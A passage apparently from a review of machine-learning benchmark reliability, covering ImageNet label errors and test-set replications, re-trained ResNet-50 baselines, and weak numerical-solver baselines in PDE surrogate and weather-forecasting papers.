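To correct the scores, they weighted the new images so that their selection frequencies matched those of the old images, which reduced the average drop from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Frequencies based on forty votes are still noisy, and allowing for that noise reduced the drop to 4.6 points by one method and 3.6 ± 1.5 by another. The remaining drop could come from overfitting, a change in what workers accept as a match, or differences between workers. If the correction is right, overfitting shared by all models probably accounts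 for no more than about five points.

The correction also changed the slope, from 1.13 in their data to 1.01 ± 0.09. Gains on the old images still carried over almost in full to the new ones, but there was no longer evidence that the gains on the new images were larger. A slope of 0.92, at the low end of the range, would mean that about 2 points of the best model's 26-point lead over AlexNet were specific to the old images.

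A third explanation is that ImageNetV2 may contain more photographs that show several objects, so models would more often name an object that is present but isn't the given label. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, cite an estimate that 30.0 percent of the old images and 34.4 percent of the new ones have more than one valid label, based on hand-checked samples of 1,000 images each. When they scored 315 models by a rule that allows as many guesses as an image has valid labels, the gap between the two test sets shrank substantially.

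The number of images with several labels can't be the whole reason, though. Even if models got all of these images wrong and all others right, a 4.4-point difference in their share would lower the score by only 4.4 points.

Wrong labels probably contribute too. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, tested 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels on both test sets. All 66 disagreed with the label on 1,892 of the 50,000 validation images, and about 61 percent of these labels were wrong. On ImageNetV2, all 66 disagreed with the label on 726 of the 10,000 images, and 67 percent of these labels were wrong according to the corrections in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024). Mislabelled images that every model was marked wrong on make up about 2.3 percent of the old set and 4.9 percent of the new one, a difference that would lower every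 model's score on the new set by about 2.5 points. This estimate is rough because different teams corrected the two sets.

These explanations overlap, so their effects can't be added up. Workers pick photographs with wrong labels or several objects less often, so correcting for selection frequency already removes some of the effect of both.

### Is the drop test-set overfitting?

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) warn in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that ImageNet scores are less trustworthy because papers report them on the validation images. One explanation for the drop is that models had overfitted to those images. *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (2020) takes this view and attributes the finding of significant overfitting to the team that built ImageNetV2, although that team had called overfitting an unlikely explanation.

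The Fisher-vector classifier lost 11.0 points, slightly more than the best neural network. This is evidence against overfitting as the main cause, because methods that nobody had tuned heavily should then have lost less. Recht and colleagues wrote the classifier's code themselves, and its top-5 accuracy was 17 points below the published figure for the method, so it is very unlikely to have been tuned for years on the validation images.

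The same team collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images on which overfitting should also have been worse, because experiments take little compute and tuning is common. The best model's accuracy fell from 98.4 to 95.5 percent, while an older method's fell from 85.6 to 73.1, so the more heavily tuned generation lost much less.

The strongest evidence against this reading is the set of images picked most often. No model had seen those photographs either, yet scores on them rose by two points. Large overfitting would have lowered scores on any new images, unless the photographs were easy enough to offset the drop.

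*Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* reports that two families of models had similar accuracy on the validation images, but one of them, trained by a method called Noisy Student, did worse on ImageNetV2. Overfitting could cause this, but so could a difference in training data, since a model trained on more varied images may cope better with slightly harder ones. Some models may have overfitted slightly, but overfitting is a poor explanation for a drop of 11 points in all the models.

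### The ReaL labels of 2020

ImageNetV2 can't reveal flaws in ImageNet's labelling procedure, because workers for both datasets only confirmed or rejected one proposed label. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) therefore relabelled ImageNet's validation images in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, showing people several candidate labels together.

The candidate labels came from the original label and from the predictions of image models. Beyer and colleagues started with 19 models and kept six whose proposals included 97 percent of the labels that experts had given to 256 images. Where all the models agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it without human review. For each of the remaining 24,889 images, five people saw up to eight candidate labels at a time and answered yes, no or maybe for each one. Seeing the options together helps people notice errors. For example, one validation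 photograph is labelled "quill", which looks plausible until "feather boa" appears beside it.

The result, called ReaL (for "reassessed labels"), has 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. Beyer and colleagues dropped the other 3,163 images, which got no label. About 29 percent of the images that people re-examined had several valid labels, either because they showed several objects or because ImageNet has classes with the same meaning, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Under ReaL, a model's first guess is correct if it matches any of the image's accepted labels.

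Every model's score rose with the new labels, and weaker models generally gained more. AlexNet went from 56.4 to 62.9 percent, ResNet-50 from 76.1 to 82.9, and the best model, a version of Noisy Student, from 88.4 to 90.6. The original ImageNet labels, scored as if they were a model's predictions, got 90.0 percent. Two models therefore matched what people saw in the images more often than the original labels did.

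Recent progress also looked smaller on ReaL. Each point gained on the original labels corresponded to a gain of 0.86 points on ReaL among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. BiT-L, a large network trained on outside data, trailed Noisy Student by 0.8 points on the original labels but by only 0.01 points, or about five images, on ReaL.

Beyer and colleagues attribute part of this to models learning ImageNet's labelling habits. Photographs labelled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet classes. A model that picked one of the valid labels at random would match the official label on 29.9 percent of these pictures. Noisy Student matched it on 71.1 percent, possibly because it had learned which of the objects ImageNet tends to name. But naming the most prominent object would also beat random choice, so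 not all of the difference is a fault.

Learning the quirks of the original labels differs from test-set overfitting. The training images are labelled in the same way as the test images, so a model can learn these quirks without anyone looking at a test score. Learning them would also help on any new test set labelled in the same way, which is why accuracy can keep rising steadily on ImageNetV2 while progress on ReaL slows.

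### ReImageNet in 2026

Later relabelling found a larger share of images with several valid labels. Volkov and colleagues report 14.9 percent in ReaL, 21.6 percent in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), which asked people to choose all the relevant labels for 10,000 images, and 33.3 percent in their own ReImageNet, published in August 2026. The share depends on how thoroughly annotators look for objects. The ReImageNet annotators first marked every object they could find, but some objects were only a few dozen pixels wide, so the team changed the rule to cover only objects that stand out at first sight.

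Seven people whom the team had trained relabelled all 50,000 validation images. They worked on groups of related classes, drew a box around each object and revised class definitions that didn't fit the pictures. The class "tiger cat", for instance, turned out to contain striped house cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers. Their counts divide the images as follows:

| Images | Original label is valid | Original label is wrong |
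|---|---|---|
| One valid label | 28,685 | 2,763 |
| Several valid labels | 15,279 | 1,387 |
| No object from any ImageNet class | – | 1,886 |

The right-hand column adds up to 6,036 images, which is the 12 percent of wrong labels mentioned earlier. Volkov and colleagues then scored ten models on the images that have at least one valid label, accepting any valid label as right:

| Model | Learned its labels from | Original labels | ReImageNet | Rank, old to new |
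|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | ImageNet | 91.3% | 91.4% | 1 to 1 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | ImageNet | 89.8% | 90.5% | 2 to 2 |
| EfficientNetV2 | ImageNet | 87.1% | 88.2% | 3 to 5 |
| SigLIP 2 (giant) | Captions | 86.7% | 89.0% | 4 to 3 |
| DINOv3 | ImageNet, by looking up similar training images | 86.5% | 87.7% | 5 to 7 |
| SigLIP 2 | Captions | 85.8% | 88.4% | 6 to 4 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 84.9% | 87.9% | 7 to 6 |
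| GPT-5.4 | General text and images | 72.5% | 77.6% | 8 to 8 |
| Qwen3-VL | General text and images | 71.0% | 77.0% | 9 to 9 |
| Gemma 4 | General text and images | 69.5% | 74.9% | 10 to 10 |

Models that learned from ImageNet's own labels gained about one point or less, while the general-purpose language models gained five or six. The first group may have learned ImageNet's labelling errors too. EVA-02 matched the original label on 43,940 images, and the original label was valid for at most about 42,570 of these. It therefore matched the original label on at least about 1,370 of the 4,150 images where ReImageNet judges that label wrong. A model choosing among 1,000 classes won't repeat a third of the errors by accident, so EVA-02 probably learned them from training images with the same kinds of labelling error. In some of these cases, especially for animal species, the model and the original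 label may be right and the new annotators wrong.

The new labels may also favour some models. While labelling, the annotators could see the predictions of OpenCLIP, which, like SigLIP, was trained on captions. In a later round of checks they saw the predictions of multimodal language models, which take both text and images as input. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that such hints may influence decisions. In an earlier study by the same group, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), annotators reviewed images on which GPT-4o's label differed from their careful relabelling. In about half of the cases they adopted its label or added it to their own. The model may have identified things they had missed, or they may have been too ready to accept its labels.

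The scoring rule also matters. Kisel and colleagues had relabelled 625 of the classes and reported gains of up to 10.8 points for language models. They counted any answer as right on the 4.3 percent of their images that showed no ImageNet class. ReImageNet leaves such images out, which is probably part of the reason its gains are smaller.

Relabelling has not settled which ImageNet labels are correct. Guo compared two sets of new labels, ReaL and ReImageNet, and found that they agree on whether the original label is right for only 86 percent of the images. According to ReaL, 15.7 percent of the original labels are wrong. The figure for ReImageNet is 11.1 percent, leaving out images that its annotators were unsure about. A difference of a few tenths of a percentage point between two models is small compared with this disagreement.

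### Label errors in harder test sets

When scores on a benchmark approach their limit, researchers often build a harder one from the images that current models still get wrong. This method also collects mislabeled images, because a correct prediction counts as an error when the label is wrong.

Guo measured the effect on the validation images, treating ReImageNet's labels as correct. Of the original labels, 11.1 percent are wrong. Keeping only the images that a single ResNet-50 misclassifies leaves a quarter of them, and 28 percent of those have a wrong label. Keeping only the images that all 66 classifiers misclassify leaves 3.8 percent, and 61 percent of those have a wrong label, so about a fifth of the mislabelled images remain, compared with fewer than 2 percent of the correctly labelled ones. Only 11 percent of the images left by this strictest filter were correctly labelled pictures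 of a single object, which are what a builder of a hard benchmark wants.

ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of this kind, contains only images that a model called CLIP misclassified in all of 324 zoomed and shifted crops. About half of its 10,980 images come from ImageNet, and Guo matched 5,646 of them to the originals. Of the 5,464 matched images with a clear answer in ReImageNet, 32 percent have no correct label among those accepted in ImageNet-Hard. One person labeled a sample of the images from other sources and found the share to be 41 percent, but was undecided on more than a quarter of the sample.

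The effect of the corrected labels on a model's score depends on how they are used. If ReImageNet's labels are added to the accepted answers, the score of the best of 103 models rises from 62.5 to 70.5 percent, but wrong original labels still count as correct. If only the new labels count, and only images that contain an ImageNet object are included, its score rises from 64.3 to 65.3 percent, which is within the margin of error.

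Label errors needn't accumulate in this way. ImageNet-A also consists of photographs that a network got wrong, but people then selected clear pictures of single objects, and the network could choose among only 200 classes. Based on one person's blind labeling of 200 images, an estimated 10 percent of the labels are wrong (range 5 to 16 percent), no higher than in ImageNet itself. The annotator couldn't decide on 60 of those images, so the true share could be higher.

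ImageNetV2 has more wrong labels than the original validation set, although nobody selected its images because models had misclassified them. Volkov and colleagues found that, among images on which GPT-5.4 and the giant SigLIP 2 gave the same answer, that answer conflicted with ReImageNet on 4.7 percent of the old images and with the official label on 11.2 percent of the new ones. They attribute the difference to wrong labels, which would mean at least 436 errors among ImageNetV2's 10,000 images. The estimate assumes that the two models are equally reliable on both sets. That is plausible for ImageNetV2 but doubtful for test sets of sketches or oddly placed objects, to which Volkov and colleagues applied the same method.

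### How far the rankings moved

The new photographs and labels changed accuracy figures by amounts ranging from a fraction of a point to more than 12 points. Rankings changed much less. In the ReaL results for 29 models, only 2 of the 406 pairs swap places. ReImageNet reverses 4 of the 45 pairs in the table above. For ImageNet-Hard, Guo found a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.93 between the order of the models before and after the strict correction, which means that about 3.5 percent of pairs changed order. No model in the top ten moved more than two places.

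The two pairs that swapped places under ReaL had been less than half a point apart. The ReImageNet reversals involved leads of 0.3 to 1.6 points, and in every one a model trained on captions overtook a model that had used ImageNet's labels. A ten-point lead, like AlexNet's in 2012, is therefore safe. A half-point lead, like the one between the best transformer and the best convolutional network in 2026, could disappear under better labels. Between models with very different training, even a lead of a point and a half may reflect which model has learned ImageNet's quirks.

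The evidence from new photographs is also limited because no replication draws from exactly the same source as the original. Recht and colleagues followed a well-documented procedure and still produced a different mix of images, so any remaining drop in accuracy could be due to overfitting or to the images. The models they tested also date from 2018 or earlier. ImageNetV2 has been public since 2019, and researchers have had years to consult it when choosing models, so it is no longer a fresh test set.

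They suggest that the makers of future benchmarks set aside a random part of the original collection and keep it hidden for several years. ImageNet's hidden test set may already be close to this, since it comes from the same random split as the validation images and few people now use it. Scoring a wide range of published models on it would show how much they have overfitted to the validation images, without any change in the source of the photographs.

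## Re-running baselines under equal conditions

Researchers used the new photographs and labels to test each ImageNet model as its makers had left it. Such tests can rank finished models, but they cannot show that a new design is better than an old one, because the old model's makers trained it with the techniques of their day and papers often copy its score from an earlier publication. When several groups re-ran old baselines with better training settings or better numerical solvers, the newer method's lead usually shrank, and sometimes the old baseline came out ahead.

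### A 2015 network with modern training

ResNet-50 appeared in 2015 and became the usual baseline for new image classifiers. Papers reported top-1 accuracies for it between 75.2 and 79.5 percent, depending on how it was trained. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) tried to find out how well the unchanged network could do.

The starting point was 76.1 percent, the accuracy of the version of the network that comes with PyTorch. Many comparisons use this figure, including the 2026 list in *MAPS*. The new recipe ran through the training images 600 times instead of 90. It also distorted the images more strongly and made extra ones by blending two photographs or pasting a piece of one into another. For these mixed images, the network made a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class, so that both labels could be right.

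With this recipe, ResNet-50 reached 80.4 percent accuracy after 110 hours of training on four graphics processors. A shorter recipe, with 100 passes through the training data, took 15 hours and reached 78.1 percent. The network's architecture was the same in every case, so the 4.3-point gain to 80.4 percent came from training alone.

Since Wightman and colleagues tuned their recipe on the validation images, part of the gain could come from overfitting to them. Two checks suggest that most of it is real. On ImageNetV2 the retrained network scored 68.7 percent, compared with 67.0 percent for the much deeper ResNet-152 with its old training. On the ReaL labels it scored 85.7 percent, compared with 82.9 percent for the same network with its old training.

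Wightman and colleagues also applied the 600-pass recipe to newer designs. The table compares six that are about as large as ResNet-50 or smaller:

| Design | Published accuracy | Lead over ResNet-50 at 76.1% | Accuracy with the new recipe | Lead over ResNet-50 at 80.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SE-ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 0.6 | 80.0% | −0.4 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.6% | 1.5 | 80.5% | 0.1 |
| ResNet-50-D | 79.3% | 3.2 | 80.7% | 0.3 |
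| RegNetY-4GF | 79.4% | 3.3 | 81.5% | 1.1 |
| ViT-S (vision transformer) | 79.8% | 3.7 | 80.6% | 0.2 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 80.1% | 4.0 | 80.4% | 0.0 |

The average lead of these six designs fell from 2.7 points to 0.2. Most of their apparent advantage came from better training, which the old baseline had not received. Efficiency can still be a reason to prefer a design. EfficientNet-B2 only ties with ResNet-50 in accuracy, but it needs about a quarter of the arithmetic per image.

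Some of the remaining leads are too small to distinguish from chance. Wightman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 100 times with the same 300-epoch recipe, changing only the random seed. Accuracy ranged from 79.50 to 79.98 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.10 points. A difference of 0.1 or 0.2 points between two single runs could therefore easily arise by chance. A paper that reported the best of 100 runs for its own method and an average run for the baseline would show a lead of about a quarter of a point even if the two methods were identical.

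### One recipe for every design

The obvious way to make conditions equal is to train all designs with the same recipe, but this can favour one of them. Wightman and colleagues tuned one 300-pass recipe for ResNet-50 and another for DeiT-S, the same small transformer that the table above lists as ViT-S. They then trained both designs with both recipes:

| | Recipe tuned for ResNet-50 | Recipe tuned for DeiT-S |
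|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| DeiT-S | 79.6% | 80.4% |

ResNet-50 did slightly better than DeiT-S when both were trained with the ResNet-50 recipe, but DeiT-S was clearly ahead when both used the DeiT-S recipe. A team that tried only one recipe would not see that the ranking depends on it. On ImageNetV2, DeiT-S was ahead with both recipes, but its lead with the ResNet-50 recipe was only 0.2 points, about the size of the random variation on that smaller test set.

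Larger designs can lose much more accuracy under a borrowed training recipe. With the 600-pass recipe, ViT-B, a bigger transformer, scored 80.4 percent instead of its published 81.8, and EfficientNetV2-rw-M, a large convolutional network, scored 80.6 instead of 84.8. The table of six designs probably understates the accuracy of some of the newer ones for the same reason.

Ideally, each design would be trained with its best possible recipe. With the best recipes found in this search, DeiT-S leads ResNet-50 by half a point, 80.4 to 79.9. No one can search every recipe, though, and more tuning of either design could change the result. A more practical condition is to give each design the same amount of tuning and report how much, so that readers at least know what the comparison held equal.

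### Two rules for comparing with a numerical solver

For differential equations, the most important baseline is usually a numerical solver. Learned surrogates are attractive because they are fast, so papers tend to report their speedup over a solver. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, give two rules for making that comparison fair.

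The first rule for a fair comparison is to match the methods in accuracy or running time. Researchers usually generate training data with a solver on a fine grid, then time the surrogate against that same solver. But the surrogate is less accurate, and the solver could also produce a less accurate answer much faster on a coarser grid. In three dimensions, doubling the cell size cuts the arithmetic about sixteenfold, so coarsening alone can make the solver about sixteen times as fast. Researchers should therefore coarsen the solver's grid until it matches the surrogate in accuracy or running time, even if the surrogate's output looks right, since a coarser solver's output often looks right too.

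The other rule is to use a numerical method that is efficient for the equation. One method can be hundreds of times faster than another on the same equation, and many machine-learning researchers lack the expertise to choose well. For smooth flows, for example, methods that represent the solution as a curve within each cell, or as a sum of waves across the whole flow, need far fewer numbers for the same accuracy than methods that store one value per cell.

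McGreivy and Hakim add some non-binding advice. A general-purpose simulation package has to be robust on many problems, so a network trained for one equation has an unfair advantage over it. They also suggest that papers justify their choice of hardware, because graphics processors speed up neural networks a lot but some solvers only a little.

### Ten published results, run again

Besides reviewing how often papers break these rules, McGreivy and Hakim re-ran the comparisons in ten of them with stronger baselines. In nine of the ten, the stronger baseline was at least 100 times as fast as the original one, and in seven it beat the learned solver. These are six of the ten results:

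| Learned method | Problem | Published claim | Against the stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| FNO | Liquid flow, 2D | Up to 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| DeepONet | Advection, 1D | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Learned flow solver for coarse grids | Liquid flow, 2D | 40 to 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| Learned formulas for derivatives | Burgers' equation, 1D | Grid 4 to 8 times coarser | 2 to 4 times fewer unknowns |
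| Physics-informed DeepONet | Burgers' equation, 1D | Up to 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Learned iterative solver | Poisson's equation, 2D | 2 to 3 times faster | 1,000 times slower |

DeepONet, like the FNO, learns to map starting conditions to solutions. Its developers compared its speed with that of a solver for the advection equation, which took 9 milliseconds on a grid of 100 cells. McGreivy and Hakim used a solver that represents the solution in each cell with a quadratic curve. It reached similar accuracy with only 13 cells and took 0.06 milliseconds on a laptop, 150 times as fast as the first solver.

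The coarse-grid flow solver had passed the equal-accuracy rule, but it was compared with a weak baseline, a method that stores average values in cells and is slow for this smooth flow. A solver that represents the flow as waves was more than 80 times as fast as that baseline on a graphics processor, which eliminated the entire published speed-up. The coarse-grid solver's developers reached the same conclusion when they repeated the test with a wave-based solver.

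Three of the ten learned methods kept a lead, two of them by a factor of seven. Some of the FNO's lead may be due to hardware, since it ran on a GPU and the stronger baseline ran on a laptop CPU.

The ten papers were not a random sample, so 7 out of 10 can't be used as a failure rate for the field. McGreivy and Hakim chose mostly highly cited papers on one- and two-dimensional problems in simple domains, where conventional solvers work best and the pair's own expertise helps most. A surrogate could do better on a complicated shape or in three dimensions. For the two DeepONet results, they also compared their own running times with published ones from other machines. The exact speed ratios are therefore rough, but the difference in machines is unlikely to explain a change from 24 times faster to 10 times slower. They asked the researchers behind every article in their review for corrections,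 and changed one of the ten results after the replies.

### PDEBench's timing table

PDEBench's own speed comparison illustrates the equal-accuracy rule. Takamoto and colleagues report that one simulation of a viscous gas on a 512 × 512 grid took the solver 582.61 seconds and the FNO 0.14 seconds, an apparent speed-up of more than 4,000 times. But the FNO first needed 107,567 seconds of training, about 30 hours.

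McGreivy and Hakim recommend reporting how many runs it takes for a surrogate to repay its costs:

break-even runs = (time to generate the training data + training time) / (solver time per run − surrogate time per run)

Counting only training, this gives 107,567 / 582.47, or about 185 runs. The 900 training simulations took another 524,000 seconds or so. Including them raises the break-even point to about 1,085 runs. The same calculation for other PDEBench timings gives very different answers:

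| Problem | Solver | FNO | Apparent speed-up | Break-even, training only | Break-even with training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viscous gas, 2D | 582.61 s | 0.14 s | 4,200 | 185 | 1,085 |
| Gas without viscosity, 3D | 60.06 s | 0.14 s | 430 | 207 | 297 |
| Pollutant spreading in groundwater, 1D | 59.83 s | 0.32 s | 190 | 820 | 9,900 |
| Shallow water, 2D | 0.62 s | 0.37 s | 1.7 | 210,000 | 213,000 |

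Almost all of the FNO's speed-up disappears against the shallow-water solver, a well-optimised Fortran program that runs on a single processor core. An engineer would have to simulate more than 200,000 collapsing columns of water before the FNO saved any time.

These comparisons still don't meet the equal-accuracy rule, because Takamoto and colleagues timed the solvers at full resolution. On the viscous gas, the FNO's normalised error is about 10 percent for fast flow and 36 percent for slow flow, so a much coarser solver might match it. In this kind of simulation, the solver's largest stable time step is proportional to the square of the cell size. Making cells four times as wide in each direction would mean 16 times fewer cells and 16 times fewer steps, cutting the solver's time to about 2.3 seconds. The FNO would then be about 16 times faster than the solver, and it would take roughly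 50,000 runs to save as much time as its training alone took. Solvers that treat viscosity implicitly, by solving for the next state as a whole, avoid this limit and might be faster still.

Nobody has shown that the coarser solver would be accurate enough, and one test in PDEBench suggests it would not be. For the two reacting chemicals, Takamoto and colleagues compared a solver run on a 128 × 128 grid with one on a 512 × 512 grid. The coarse solver's RMSE was 0.18, compared with 0.0081 for the FNO, which was trained on the fine results. A surrogate can therefore be more accurate than a solver on the same coarse grid. But the coarse solver's normalised error was 2.8, worse than predicting zero everywhere. These simulations start from random noise at every grid point, so the coarse run may have started from a noticeably different state, which would make the test unfair to the solver. Takamoto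 and colleagues call for more tests at other resolutions.

PDEBench acknowledges that a fair runtime comparison "is challenging because these method classes are usually optimized for different hardware setups". It reports timings for the gas solver and the networks on the same graphics processor, and says it is "surely debatable" whether this was fair.

### Matching the accuracy before timing

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, trained the FNO on steady flow through porous material and compared it with a multigrid solver, which uses a series of coarser grids to speed up its work. For each trained FNO, they timed the solver on the coarsest grid that gave an error no larger than the FNO's, so the solver only had to match the FNO's accuracy.

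On a 512 × 512 grid, the solver took 437 milliseconds and the FNO about 10, an apparent speed-up of about 45 times. But the FNO's error depended mainly on how many solutions it had trained on, and hardly at all on the grid size. With 500 training solutions, its error was about 1 percent. The solver matched that on a 64 × 64 grid in 8.9 milliseconds, slightly less time than the FNO needed, so the FNO could never make up for its upfront computing time. With 1,000 training solutions, the FNO was more accurate and the solver needed a finer grid to match it, but the FNO still needed about 920,000 runs to break even. The FNO did best on small grids, breaking even after about 31,000 runs when trained on 1,000 solutions at 64 × 64.

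The study covers one two-dimensional equation. The solver ran on a single CPU core and the FNO on a GPU, which favours the FNO. Huang and colleagues did not tune the FNO further, so a better-tuned one might have needed fewer training solutions for the same accuracy, although the tuning would have required more computation.

By their formula for the break-even point, if each training solution takes at least as much computing time as one run of the matched solver, the surrogate has to run more times than it had training examples before it can save any time, however fast each run is. In the 2020 paper that introduced the FNO, a single run took 0.005 seconds instead of the solver's 2.2, a speed-up of 440. The main application needed 30,000 runs, which would have taken the solver a little over 18 hours. Generating the data and training the FNO took about 12 hours, so the overall speed-up was 1.5.

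Surrogates are easier to justify when the training data already exist or serve several projects, because their makers then don't have to count the computation used to generate the data. Each additional use also spreads the training computation over more results.

### Which benchmark the methods meet on

Even when each method gets equal training, the result of a comparison can depend on the choice of test problems. Huang and colleagues collected published scores for the FNO and the U-Net from three benchmarks. By their count, the FNO beat the U-Net on all eleven tasks in PDEBench, 43 percent of those in CFDBench and 20 percent of those in APEBench. CFDBench tests flows with changed boundaries, fluids and shapes, and APEBench tests long chains of predictions.

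The PDEBench figure doesn't match PDEBench's own tables, where the U-Net has the lower RMSE in seven of the 35 settings that list both networks. Five of the seven are for flow through porous material, where the U-Net has the lower error at every strength of the driving force. The other two are nearly ties, with errors of 0.081 and 0.082 in one and both errors below one ten-millionth in the other. Takamoto and colleagues noticed the U-Net's advantage on porous material and suspect that the problem resembles the image tasks the U-Net was designed for.

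The FNO therefore won in 28 of 35 settings, or 80 percent. The CFDBench figure may also be too low. Huang and colleagues also give 43 percent as the share of CFDBench tasks on which the FNO came first among seven models, so its share against the U-Net alone is at least that high and could be higher. The reversal across the three benchmarks is large enough to remain after both corrections.

PDEBench's mix of problems may be part of the explanation. In 25 of the 35 settings, whatever leaves one side of the domain re-enters on the other. The FNO describes a state as a sum of repeating waves, which suits such domains, and it won in 23 of the 25. It won five of the other ten, but all five losses were on flow through porous material, so the cause could be that problem rather than the edges of the domain.

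Training could also explain some of the difference between the U-Net and the FNO. Takamoto and colleagues tried three ways of training the U-Net for repeated steps and kept the most stable one, but otherwise used the FNO's schedule. As with ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, sharing a schedule may favour the design it was tuned for.

Rankings also vary between tasks within a single benchmark. Huang and colleagues measured this with Kendall's W, which is 1 if the methods rank in the same order on every task and close to 0 if the orders have little in common. It was 0.32 for seven models on CFDBench, 0.15 for five on APEBench and 0.10 for eleven kinds of physics-informed network on PINNacle. The eighteen complete PINNacle tasks had eight different winners. The choice of variant explained 6 to 8 percent of the variation in error, while the match between variant and task explained 40 to 43 percent. These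 results give little support to any claim that one of these variants is the best in general.

Dehghani and colleagues (2021) argued in *The Benchmark Lottery* that a method can seem superior because of the benchmarks its field happens to use, and showed that choosing different tasks can considerably change how methods rank. A developer can also pick the benchmark after seeing the scores. For example, someone promoting the FNO could truthfully report only its PDEBench results, and someone promoting the U-Net could report only its APEBench results. Reporting both benchmarks, or choosing the tasks before running the methods, would remove most of this freedom.

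*FD-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for fluid simulation, separates learned simulators into the part that handles space, the part that steps forward in time and the error that training minimises, and tests the options for each under one experimental setup. This makes it easier to tell whether a network performs better because of its design or because of how it was trained. It also compares the networks directly with conventional solvers, which PDEBench's accuracy tables do not.

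The same baseline can give different results on the same task when different researchers run it. Huang and colleagues cite an independent re-run of the FNO on its original datasets whose errors were 1.3 to 2.2 times the published ones, and 1.5 to 4.5 times when the re-run left out one scaling step. Their own FNO for porous material had 0.6 to 0.7 times the published error. They also re-ran a newer network, GON, using its developers' code, and its mean squared error on every nontrivial test was 1.8 to 40 times the reported value. A new method that beats the FNO's published score by 30 percent may therefore still lose to a carefully trained FNO.

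### Weather forecasts on equal terms

The same issues arise in weather forecasting, where the conventional methods are stronger. The first WeatherBench included coarse-grid physical forecasts in an attempt to follow the equal-runtime rule. The version on a 210 km grid used about 2,400 times less computing than the operational forecast, but its three-day error for the 500 hPa geopotential was less than twice the operational forecast's and less than half the neural network's.

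Nobody had tuned the IFS for such coarse grids, so its forecasts on them were weak baselines. Beating one therefore shows little about physical forecasting in general.

This problem largely went away when Pangu-Weather and GraphCast had lower errors than the operational HRES forecast and also ran far faster, so a fair comparison didn't require slowing HRES down or speeding it up. Training time is also easier to recover in weather forecasting. Pangu-Weather took about 74,000 GPU-hours to train, and an IFS forecast on the 9 km grid takes about 53 computer-hours. Treating these hours as equal is crude, but it suggests that training breaks even after about 1,400 forecasts, which a centre running 50 forecasts twice a day would reach in two weeks. The training data was free for the developers because the European centre had already produced ERA5 for other purposes.

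The forecasts being compared must also start from the same data. WeatherBench 2 includes physical forecasts that start from ERA5, as most machine-learning models do, so these are the better baseline for judging whether a network has learned to predict the atmosphere better than the physical equations do. However, they use the 2016 version of the IFS, so on a test year of 2020 they lack four years of improvements to the model. For a forecaster choosing a system, the operational forecast is the better baseline, provided the machine-learning model also starts from the operational analysis. Wessel and colleagues tested GenCast and WeatherNext 2 this way.

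Statistically corrected forecasts may be the fairest baseline for machine-learning weather models. Physical models make repeated errors, such as predicting temperatures that are too high in certain valleys, and weather services correct new forecasts by comparing past ones with what happened. A machine-learning model learns many such corrections because it trains on decades of past weather. Comparing it with a raw physical forecast therefore gives only the machine-learning model the benefit of the historical record. The corrected forecast is also closer to what the public would otherwise receive.

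In that test the correction removed about half of WeatherNext 2's lead over the IFS ensemble and about four-fifths of GenCast's, so most of GenCast's advantage could have come from an adjustment to the existing system that takes little compute. A fully equal comparison would apply the same kind of correction to the machine-learning systems too. It would probably help WeatherNext 2 less, since its training already minimises CRPS directly, but it might widen GenCast's narrow lead again.

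## Reviews of published papers: how often comparisons are unfair

McGreivy and Hakim had picked the ten papers they re-ran, so they could not use them to estimate how common weak baselines are. They therefore searched for every paper that compared a learned solver with a conventional one on fluid problems, and graded the comparisons. Of the 76 papers that claimed to beat the conventional solver, 60 (79 percent) used a weak baseline.

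### How McGreivy and Hakim graded the papers

McGreivy and Hakim first listed researchers in the area and read the titles of everything those researchers had published since 2016. They then went through every paper that cited one of two well-known learned solvers, and added the co-authors of each relevant paper to the list. When the search ended on 1 April 2023, they had 258 researchers and 358 candidate papers. Keyword searches found nothing new, though they may have missed some little-cited work.

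The review included 82 papers that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared the learned method's speed, or a stand-in for speed such as the number of grid cells, with that of a numerical solver. Of these, 76 claimed that the learned method outperformed the solver, four reported that it did worse, and two reported similar or mixed results.

The review excludes weather and climate, solid mechanics, quantum mechanics, and inverse problems, in which researchers infer an equation's unknown parameters from measurements. It also excludes flow through porous material and reaction–diffusion equations, both of which are in PDEBench. It leaves out PINNs because McGreivy and Hakim considered it well established that these networks are slower than numerical solvers.

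For each of the 76 papers, the pair graded one main claim. They took a number from the abstract if there was one, such as "56 times faster", and otherwise looked in the conclusion, the introduction and the main text, in that order. They then checked whether the comparison was at equal accuracy or equal running time, and whether the numerical method was efficient for that equation. Sixty papers failed at least one of these checks, two were doubtful and 14 passed both.

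Checking the equal-accuracy rule takes little judgement, because a paper usually shows whether its authors coarsened the solver's grid to match the network's accuracy. At least 41 papers broke this rule. Checking the efficiency rule takes expert knowledge, and 25 papers broke it. Six of these failed because McGreivy and Hakim had obtained much better results with another baseline, and three because they reported a stronger baseline in the text than in the abstract. In 13 others, McGreivy and Hakim judged the baseline far less efficient than the best methods for that type of equation, and the remaining three had various faults. Even without the efficiency rule, at least 54 percent of the papers had a weak baseline.

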